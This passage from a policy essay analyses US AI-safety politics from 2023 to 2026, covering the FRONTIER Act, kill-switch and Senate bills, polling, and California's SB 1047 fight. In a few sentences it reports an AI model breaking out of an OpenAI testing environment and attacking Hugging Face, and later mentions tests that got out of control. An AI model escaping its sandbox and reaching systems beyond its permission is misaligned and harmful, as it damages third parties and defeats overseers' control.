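So the administration could be frightened into acting, but its actions gave developers no rule they could read in advance and gave the public little to inspect. In August the White House shared an outline of its voluntary framework with a handful of technology companies and published nothing. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked to see the outline, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release it.

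### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Two days after Trump signed the order, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft bill in the House, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

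In exchange, the draft would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Safety groups attacked this part most. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to loss of control but didn't think the duties justified preemption. Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Few of these critics objected that the bill would be too hard on AI companies.

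Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the safety part and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Its duties grow with the size of the developer, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months must also publish a risk framework, follow it, and undergo a yearly independent audit.
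- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer must also retain a government-licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time.

The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

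The bill would still let developers decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model, by weighing its benefits against its risks. The government would step in only in an emergency. ARI objected to leaving that choice to companies that have a strong incentive to release. It also objected that the narrower preemption clause now had no end date. The new clause covers only transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, which was enough to win over the consumer group Public Knowledge, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But it targets the three state frontier safety laws, so it would override the strictest state rules on catastrophic risk.

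The 10^26 threshold could also become a problem. A new Commerce official could raise it by rule, but no power to lower it appears in the summary. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation, the law would not cover those models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The week Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, news broke that an OpenAI test had led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, as saying that a model had broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems "it was never supposed to touch".

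The attack gave the bill publicity but didn't produce it, since the sponsors had already been revising their June draft for weeks. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the deadline for reporting an incident shrank from 15 days in the draft to 72 hours in the bill, and calls the change wise after such a week. New York's law already had a 72-hour deadline, so the attack may have had nothing to do with that change either.

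A second bill was a more direct response. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed that AI companies build in a "kill switch" that a human could activate. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill to the attack. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

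Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An incident with a named victim and a company to blame, which is close to what Birkland means by a focusing event, was enough to get bills written but not to bring them to a vote.

### A resignation and nineteen days of talks

The alarm grew again in early September, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that the labs' race to develop self-improving models might end in human extinction. Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke publicly about existential risk.

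By 10 September three senators were negotiating a safety bill: Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and majority leader John Thune. LaCasse writes that people close to the talks said Coxon's resignation was the main motive and the bill was the only realistic chance of passing anything before the midterms. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce it within a week.

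They were discussing a duty of care. Companies would have to show they were taking reasonable precautions against harm, and the commerce secretary could ask for proof, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, Stan reports. Cruz's participation is striking because he had attacked AI safety standards the year before.

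Members of Congress also pushed for action that month. Hawley and Blumenthal called for a vote on their testing bill, writing that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about whether AI agents could cause havoc. Hawley also began an inquiry into OpenAI's part in the July attack, with 16 questions for Sam Altman. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, reports that seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House urged their leaders to act on "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur".

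Twenty organizations asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits in a letter published by ARI (2026). Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies signed alongside the AI safety groups. Child-safety advocates had shown little interest in state laws on frontier AI, so their signatures are a small sign that the coalition had widened.

The people who control the agenda were unmoved. Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before its imminent six-week recess, which ran past Election Day. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them, as Solender reports. Two days later Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms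 was essentially gone.

On 29 September, nineteen days after the talks became public, Cruz and Klobuchar acknowledged that they had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying that there was no bipartisan agreement on the text and that a committee could take it up only after the election. Preemption was probably part of the difficulty, because the draft would have overridden state laws and the 20 organizations had just asked senators not to do that. The approaching election can't have helped. Senators who make hard concessions also want some prospect that the bill will become law, and neither Johnson nor Trump was offering one.

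### Two House proposals after the election

Attention to AI continued after the campaign. On 19 November the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a new bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and let the government stop dangerous models in an emergency. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could go further. Maloy, who represents Utah, cited this freedom for states as a reason to support it.

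That makes it a direct rival to the FRONTIER Act on the question that had divided supporters of regulation since June. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act the same day, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published their text on 2 December, but only as a discussion draft.

Neither bill is likely to pass in the few weeks this Congress has left, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in January. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes members already looking to the next Congress. House Democrats have been preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power. Senator Bernie Sanders wants far more, including a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

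### OpenAI's return to mandatory rules

On 9 September, in the week of Coxon's resignation, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also promised to support some state safety laws, common standards with other labs, and global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". The company emailed congressional offices the same day and urged them to act.

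OpenAI was largely returning to an earlier position. In 2023 it had openly favored licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. It later opposed some of the binding rules that states proposed, then endorsed Illinois's audits. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* presents the companies' voluntary commitments and testing partnerships as parts of a safety framework that the United States largely already had. By September OpenAI wanted Congress to make such measures mandatory.

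OpenAI had obvious reasons to sound cooperative. Its own test had led to the July attack, and a Senate subcommittee was about to investigate. A federal law might also spare it from a range of state laws. And a company risks little by supporting mandatory rules in general, until a specific bill would delay one of its releases. But whether or not OpenAI was sincere, its statement made it harder for opponents of regulation to argue, as they long had, that safety rules would cripple American companies, because one of the biggest of those companies was now asking for them.

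### 2023 and 2026 side by side

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What set it off | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two open letters about future harm | A model withheld for its hacking ability, an attack on a real company, and warnings from AI company staff |
| Who asked for rules | Researchers, some senators and company leaders, including Altman | Members of both parties, 20 organizations, AI company staff and OpenAI |
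| Strictest prominent proposals | Licensing; a six-month pause in training | Power to suspend a model; a duty of care; a ban on superintelligence |
| Most detailed federal text on frontier models | An executive order with a duty to report | Bills with audits, licensed verifiers, emergency orders and daily fines |
| Federal duties on frontier developers at the end | A duty to report on models above 10^26 operations | No general duty; export controls in individual cases |
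| State frontier safety laws at the end | None | Three |

In the House, forecasts broadly drove the first wave of attention and incidents drove the second, with members repeatedly citing the July attack. In the Senate, the most serious negotiation began after a resignation and a prediction of extinction, much as in 2023. The reaction to Mythos fell between these two patterns, because people responded to what the model could do before anyone had used it to do harm. If warnings still move senators, the next alarm could come before any accident.

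The proposals didn't become uniformly stricter. Unlike the earlier licensing proposals, the FRONTIER Act would not make a developer get permission before releasing a model. The 2026 proposals are more detailed, with bills that define an incident, set deadlines, and specify who pays the auditor. In 2023 Congress mostly had ideas about what a bill might contain.

At the end of 2023, the federal government had a more general duty in force than it has now, though that duty had little immediate effect. State laws have more than made up for the difference. They include the three frontier laws and California's two bills on outside checks of AI companies, SB 813 and AB 1405, which the state enacted in September 2026.

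### Stronger each time, or voluntary each time

Someone who thinks the issue returns stronger each time can point to the breadth of support and the quality of the bills. Lawmakers also had much more to draw on when attention returned, because work from the earlier wave was available. The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold as Biden's revoked order and nearly the same definition of catastrophic harm as California's SB 53, and its independent verifiers resemble those in SB 813, though the sponsors may not have copied any of these.

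But there was also much more cause for alarm in 2026. Worries about the future led to a binding federal duty eleven months after ChatGPT's release, while an actual attack by AI agents has not led to one in more than four months. Washington arguably responded less than it did in 2023, relative to the size of the alarm, and the obvious difference is who was president.

The gloomier conclusion is that each alarm ends in voluntary promises, such as the seven companies' commitments of July 2023, the Seoul promises of 2024 and the framework of 2026. The 20 organizations similarly complained that voluntary transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards.

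This is too strong as a general rule. Biden's voluntary commitments came three months before an order that included a binding duty. Sixteen months after Seoul, California required large developers to publish the kind of plans that companies had promised there. Promises can lead to rules, because companies that have said they will do something have trouble arguing that it can't be done. They can also reduce the pressure for rules. A secret framework is more likely to reduce that pressure, since outsiders can't check whether companies follow it or copy it into a law.

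Alarm about AI reliably brings back attention, even under a president who calls the danger a hoax, and it leads to better bills. It has not produced a federal statute on frontier models under either party, but three years and two presidents are too few to show that it can't.

### If 2026 fades as well

A skeptic can reply that this is a repeat of 2023. On this view, fear surged in an election year, everyone wanted to be seen acting, and the bills will be forgotten by 2028.

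That may turn out to be right about 2026, but it doesn't show that 2023 was only a passing shock. If it had been, the Trump administration should have had no trouble ignoring a new alarm. A second surge that fades is what we would expect if shocks recur. Two passing shocks in four years would also call for a different plan than one, because someone would need to have a text ready for the third.

The skeptic has a stronger case against the claim of a lasting shift. The alarms of 2026 came about two and a half months apart on average. If attention halves every six months, about three quarters of the attention from each alarm would have remained when the next one came, so the year had no quiet period that could show where attention settles. Events since the election suggest that attention holds up, but only a few weeks have passed, and members who are about to join a majority have other reasons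 to publish drafts.

How often AI causes alarm will depend mainly on the technology itself. The shocks of 2026 came from models that could hack, tests that got out of control, and people building these systems who were frightened by where the work was going. More capable models will probably produce more of all three. But incidents can become routine, as mass shootings partly have in American politics, and a public that has heard several predictions of extinction may stop listening.

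Reintroducing the bills in January will take their sponsors almost no effort, so it will be poor evidence of lasting interest. Committee work would be better evidence because committee time is scarcer. If committees work through the FRONTIER Act or the SAFE AI Act during a stretch of 2027 with no new incident, it will be harder to argue that interest in AI governance is only temporary. If committees don't take up the bills until another model escapes a test, that interest will be better described as a series of reactions to shocks.

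## Whether advocates misjudged what was politically achievable

Critics of the 2023 strategy argue that because prime ministers and senators wanted to meet safety advocates, the advocates overestimated their own power and thought strong laws were within reach. Anton Leicht made a version of this case in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* on 17 February 2025, days after the Paris summit.

### Why politicians listened in 2023

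Leicht argues that politicians in 2023 knew they didn't understand AI, and that good explanations were scarce. Safety advocates could provide these explanations, often from leading researchers, and added their own warnings and proposals. Leicht's main example is Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, whose repeated meetings with safety advocates led to the UK's safety institute and the Bletchley summit.

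This advantage was bound to fade as politicians learned more. By 2025 many also thought they understood AI better than they did, which made them harder to brief. The advocates no longer looked neutral, because their positions on SB 1047 were public. Republicans who heard the old proposals presented as national security measures would recognize them as what Democrats had wanted a year earlier.

Some politicians still have no first impression of the issue. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum post by an advocate, estimates that at least a third of the policymakers the writer met in international forums didn't know that serious people see a big problem. But Leicht was writing only about the main AI powers, which matter most for frontier rules.

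### Three kinds of leverage

Once politicians no longer needed the issue explained to them, advocates had to give them a political reason to act. That reason could be that voters cared, that a party had adopted the cause, or that the policy required so little political sacrifice that both parties could pass it without a fight. Leicht thinks AI safety had none of these.

Voters approved of safety rules but gave them little weight compared with other issues. A politician could therefore ignore AI safety without losing votes, while opponents of regulation could appeal to economic growth, which voters rank much higher. Leicht partly blames the advocates. Many came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and like that movement they focused on elites and had little to offer the general public.

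A party that adopts a policy can pass it the next time it wins, and its opponents rarely manage to repeal everything. Leicht called AI safety "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", but Democrats had not campaigned on it and hardly protested when Trump turned against it. Leicht saw little hope that they would make it a priority in 2026 or 2028.

"Secret Congress" is a nickname for the way Congress passes bipartisan laws on subjects few voters follow. It works for policies with small downsides, because large ones give one side a reason to start a public fight. Safety rules might slow American companies and raise fears of losing to China, and they would require Republicans to go against their deregulation agenda.

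It is hard to combine a public campaign with a quiet deal, because a deal is harder to reach quietly once voters care about the issue. In early 2025, AI safety had enough attention to attract opponents, but not enough to make politicians worry about ignoring it.

### Support for rules

Polls support Leicht's claim about public approval. In 2025 Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80 percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Among Republicans, 79 percent chose the rules. Gallup's partner in the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, promotes American competitiveness in technology, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

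But the question didn't specify any rules. When Gallup asked who should write them, 54 percent chose the government and 53 percent chose companies agreeing on a shared set (people could choose both). Some of the 80 percent would evidently accept self-regulation.

The options offered in a poll seem to affect its results more than the sponsor does. Fox News (2026) found in May that voters preferred protecting the public interest to promoting innovation by 80 percent to 19. A month later, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, reported that voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8. In the same survey, 63 percent chose a temporary ban on more powerful systems when the only alternative was no regulation, but only 21 percent chose a ban over mandatory standards. Supporters and opponents of a pause could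 therefore both quote the survey accurately while giving very different figures for support for a ban.

Public support falls only a little as proposals get stricter. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 percent of adults want independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80 percent would let the federal government block a risky one.

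It is harder to say whether support has grown, because pollsters rarely repeat each other's questions. Two comparisons point in opposite directions, and the wording differs too much for either to mean anything. In September 2024, 72 percent of Americans told YouGov that they wanted more regulation of the AI industry, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). In early 2026, 65 percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, which suggests that support fell. Gallup's 80 percent in 2025 and Quinnipiac's 86 percent in September 2026, both from questions that mentioned slower development, suggest that it rose.

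Gallup and Bentley University have repeatedly asked Americans about AI itself rather than its regulation. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. Concern fell and then returned, as the recurring shocks reading predicts. Among adults aged 18 to 29, however, the share fell from 30 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2024, then rose to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. Young adults' opinion of AI was therefore already getting worse while Washington was losing interest in safety.

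People who dislike AI may be thinking mostly about work. In the same survey, 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was an extremely or very important goal for government policy, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent held that view. Action on catastrophic risk therefore has some public support, but that support is mixed with worries about work that a jobs program might address just as well.

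### AI's rank among voters' concerns

Estimates of the share of people who considered AI an important issue in 2026 range from under 1 percent to 35 percent, mainly because some questions let people name only one or two issues, while others let them call every issue important.

| Question | Answer for AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country, in people's own words (Gallup (2026), January to July) | Under 0.5% in six months of seven, 1% in April | Government and poor leadership: 28% in July |
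| What drove your vote (Cygnal, after the election) | 1%, the lowest of the options | – |
| Extremely important to your vote for Congress (Gallup, October) | 30%, for data center construction | Iran: 47% |
| Among the most important issues for your vote (AP-NORC, October) | 35% | Health care: 69% |

The Gallup category in the first row is "advancement of computers/technology", the closest to AI. EconoTimes gives the two October results, and *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) also puts the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top. The Cygnal figure comes from *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). When Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

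People will support strict AI regulation when a pollster suggests it, but very few vote on the issue. Leicht described this pattern 21 months before the election. An advocate who looked only at the 80 percent figures would have greatly overestimated how much pressure senators felt.

### Whether salience has risen since Leicht wrote

AI has probably become more important to the public since February 2025, though no poll cited here asked the same question then and in late 2026. The share naming AI in response to Gallup's open question barely changed in the first seven months of 2026. Its only reading of 1 percent came in April, the month of the Mythos announcement, but in a sample of about 1,200, one respondent can determine whether the share rounds to 0 or 1 percent. The series also ends just before the news of the attack on Hugging Face.

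The other evidence is less rigorous. In a 2026 interview with Leicht, the host of ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* says that salience feels very different from six months earlier. *Best practices already exist* (2026), a forum post by the founder of an AI safety training program, counts 39 members of Congress, including 18 Republicans, who had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work). That was up from "a handful" in early 2023.

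The post adds that this number doubles about every 5.5 months, but that rate can't have held for the whole period. At that rate, five members in early 2023 would have become more than 700 by mid-2026, and Congress has 535. On average, the number has doubled closer to once a year since 2023. Members also risk much less by making a public remark than by casting a vote.

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that once the public cares about an AI issue, policy on it depends more on the general mood than on the merits, because politicians attach AI to grievances they already campaign on. Leicht therefore doesn't see rising salience as a clear gain, but does think it helps to block policies. Opponents of the ban on state AI laws, for example, ranged from Nashville musicians to people who fear extinction, and they needed to agree only that they disliked the ban. Writing good rules for frontier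 AI takes precision, so Leicht would keep that work away from public attention for as long as possible.

The midterms partly support this view. Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, said in a discussion reported by Mills that voters weren't angry about "any one very specific thing" AI was doing, but felt that the world was slipping out of their control. That mood led to votes against data centers, but those votes do little about catastrophic risk. Working quietly has not succeeded in Congress either. The private Senate talks on a safety bill stalled within three weeks of becoming public.

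### When companies asked for rules

Advocates had another reason for optimism in 2023: the companies seemed to agree with them. Altman endorsed licensing, and the heads of three leading labs signed the extinction statement. Industries usually resist regulation, so this was evidence that a law might pass.

It was weak evidence, though, because Congress had no bill on frontier models for the companies to accept or reject. When California produced one, SB 1047, much of the industry fought it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, points out that OpenAI went from calling regulation essential to lobbying against the bill in fifteen months. Anthropic at first opposed the bill, then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". Eight Democratic members of Congress also wrote to Governor Newsom to warn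 of harm to California's "innovation economy".

AI Now links the companies' reversal to the wider shift towards deregulation, but that can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, when Biden was president and Harris might have succeeded him. A company can also sincerely want a federal licensing system and object to a particular state bill. But the companies' support kept shrinking after the election. According to Brookings, Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that there was no need for regulation. In August 2025, a political network called Leading the Future launched with about $100 million in backing from investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. It has supported candidates from both parties to try to influence AI rules.

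By then, anyone still relying on the 2023 statements was ignoring better evidence. OpenAI has since changed course again. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory requirements. The public is suspicious of such offers. In Verasight's poll, 43 percent thought that rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they would mainly protect the public.

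### What access achieved

Access produced results in 2023, and Leicht calls the early successes impressive. *Best practices already exist* calls the competent government agencies now working on AI "a small miracle" and credits a decade of work to train people for them. *The invisible side of AI governance* argues that the AI safety community gives too little weight to work inside ministries and international bodies because most strategic writing on LessWrong describes visible efforts such as open letters and press work. Outsiders can't easily check how much the less visible work achieves, but Britain, which had no AI safety institute before 2023, still has one under another name.

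Advocates' access to leaders got results where one person could make the decision. A prime minister can set up an institute or host a summit, and a president can sign an order, but a statute usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, which no single meeting can secure. Advocates who inferred from their success with Sunak that they could get a statute through Congress were generalizing from the easiest cases.

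Some advocates may have expected the policy window to close soon and taken what they could get quickly. The *Intelligence Rising* paper warned before the 2024 election that governments' interest might not last, so the idea was at least in circulation. Advocates in 2023 went for institutes, summits and executive orders, as someone with that expectation would have. But those were also the easiest things to get, so the choice doesn't prove that advocates expected the window to close.

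### Was 2025 too pessimistic?

The advice in Leicht's essay has held up less well than its diagnosis. Leicht warned advocates against joining state-level fights, including another like the one over SB 1047 in California. Seven months later Newsom signed SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed. Leicht's main objection was that state laws would achieve little and make enemies, so their passage alone doesn't refute it. But the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic harm in nearly the same way as SB 53, which suggests that the state law had some influence in Washington.

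Leicht was also too pessimistic about the Democrats. They now plan to introduce a large number of AI bills, though voters don't yet see AI as a Democratic issue. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

The essay accepted that an accident could change the politics of AI but advised against waiting for one, since AI might seem safe until a catastrophe. In 2026 the alarms came without a catastrophe, which nobody could have counted on. Whittlestone gave better advice in 2025, recommending that advocates draft rules that were not yet politically possible and have them ready for "a stunning new capability or a high-profile AI failure", both of which came the next year.

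People who decided in early 2025 that extra effort on frontier safety would achieve very little were therefore wrong about the states and about how soon attention would return, but they have been right about Congress so far.

### Passing a rule and keeping it

Advocates could have made two separate mistakes. They could have overrated the chance of getting a law passed, or they could have overrated how long their gains would last. The chance that a rule is in force some years later depends on both:

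P(in force later) = P(adopted) × P(survives, if adopted)

Suppose an advocate in 2023 gave an executive order a 90 percent chance of adoption and, if adopted, a 50 percent chance of surviving the next election. The order would have a 45 percent chance of being in force after the election. A federal statute with a 5 percent chance of passing and a 90 percent chance of surviving would have a 4.5 percent chance. On these made-up numbers, the order was ten times as likely to be in force, and the statute would have needed a 50 percent chance of passing to match it. Biden's order could therefore have been worth pursuing even for someone who expected it to be short-lived.

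The record is clearest on federal legislation. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI in four years, under presidents of both parties, even after an attack on a real company. Anyone who thought in 2023 that such a law was likely almost certainly overrated its chances, though how many advocates made that mistake depends on what they predicted at the time. After the veto of SB 1047, the mistake was to underrate the chances of state legislation, since three states' frontier laws passed within about two years.

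Evidence that advocates overrated how long their gains would last is more mixed. Within about two years, the summits had become less focused on safety, the companies' support had weakened and Biden's order had been revoked. But the order was revoked because of a close election, so its loss doesn't show that giving it even odds of lasting was a mistake. The hope for "a lasting international consensus" that Leicht attributes to advocates is a better example of this error, because the summits were drifting away from safety before Trump won.

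No government has yet repealed a frontier safety law, but the oldest American one, SB 53, is only a little over fourteen months old. Biden's executive order was slightly older when Trump revoked it.

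## Whether overreach provoked the backlash

Advocates who overrate their chances may only waste effort. Some critics make a more serious charge, that safety advocates asked for too much too early and so created the opposition they now face. The argument has four steps:

1. Advocates asked for strict rules against harms that nobody had yet seen.
2. The harms did not arrive when people expected them, so the warnings seemed exaggerated.
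3. Companies, investors and researchers who disliked the rules organized against them.
4. These opponents stayed organized after the first fight and made later laws harder to pass.

*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) made this case a month after Trump's election. Rules against future dangers impose immediate burdens without visibly improving anyone's life, so they are easy to campaign against. Leicht thought California's SB 1047 had left behind "a galvanized opposition" whose members now knew each other and knew which attacks worked. He allows two exceptions. Advocates should have pushed harder if 2023 was the only chance to regulate, and waiting for clearer evidence is a mistake if AI becomes dangerous suddenly.

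The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt is much harsher in Techdirt's *2024*, blaming an "AI panic" for the backlash against it. Weiss-Blatt lists proposals that already look extreme. The Center for AI Safety had suggested banning open-source models trained with more than 10^23 operations, which would have covered Meta's Llama 2. Another proposal asked for a 20-year pause. A US government-funded report by the firm Gladstone AI suggested jail time for people who released certain models.

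Llama 2 caused no catastrophe, so the criticism of that threshold is fair. But none of these proposals became law, and SB 1047 set its threshold a thousand times higher. The proposals and the bill are linked through the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. This gave opponents some reason to suspect that the bill was only a beginning.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. It also covered some models that developers made by spending over $10 million to train a covered model further.

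The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if a person doing the same thing would be committing a crime.

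Developers of covered models would have had to:

- protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely
- write, publish and follow a safety protocol
- test the model before release, and keep it off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours

Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and set up a Board of Frontier Models. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum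 penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

People disagreed about how much the bill demanded. *What Comes After SB 1047?*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, called it sweeping and noted that the public debate had hardly touched the customer checks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called its requirements "not onerous", since they resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) adds that developers already had a legal duty to take reasonable care, which the bill mostly spelled out. Each requirement was modest for a company that could spend $100 million on one training run, but there were many of them, and each gave somebody a reason to object.

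### Whether concessions reduced opposition

Wiener weakened the bill considerably in August 2024. The June version had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Wiener replaced this with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American law. The amendments also removed the threat of perjury charges, dropped a planned state agency, and limited most civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. But developers now had to publish their safety protocols, and the final text started audits two years earlier than the June version.

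The changes won over Anthropic, whose chief executive called the new version "substantially improved", according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*. Most other opponents stayed opposed:

- Eight groups acknowledged in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that supporters had amended the bill in good faith. They still wanted a veto because the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.
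- Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two House Democrats from California, praised the "great improvements" and liked the whistleblower protections and public reporting, but asked the legislature to reject the bill.
- OpenAI (2024) argued that frontier rules belonged to the federal government. Wiener replied that the company had not criticized a single provision, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports.
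- The country's largest business lobby called the requirements premature in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

Opposition in the state Senate grew as the bill got weaker. Senators first passed it by 32 votes to 1. After the amendments, it passed the Assembly by 49 to 15 and then the Senate by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The most likely explanation is that the campaign against the bill had reached more senators by then.

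Leicht was therefore right that critics kept fighting after Wiener made concessions. But this counts against the theory that the bill's strictness provoked them, because weakening it should have calmed them. OpenAI objected to a state regulating frontier models at all, and NetChoice's group objected to regulating developers. Wiener could not have satisfied either without giving up the bill.

A defender of the theory can reply that the first draft had already turned people against the bill. Kohler and Klaus think the bill became a "lightning rod" partly because the original contained perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language. People who attack a draft in public rarely return to endorse a better one. If the first draft was the problem, Wiener should have started with something like the August text, which is a much narrower lesson than staying out of legislation.

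The public did not join the backlash. In a poll using a neutral question that supporters and opponents had agreed on, Californians favored the bill by 62 to 25 percent, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed it. Google, Meta, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, opposed it.

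### Why Newsom vetoed it

When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, he unexpectedly objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could create "a false sense of security", he wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and asked for rules based on evidence. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

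Few people on either side believed the point about small models. The newsletter thezvi notes that Newsom had worried about a "chilling effect" on industry only weeks earlier, and that he would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill. Astral Codex Ten suggests that donors influenced him, particularly the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall campaign. That is speculation, but Newsom added to the doubts about the small-model point in 2025 by signing SB 53, which also applies only to developers of very large models.

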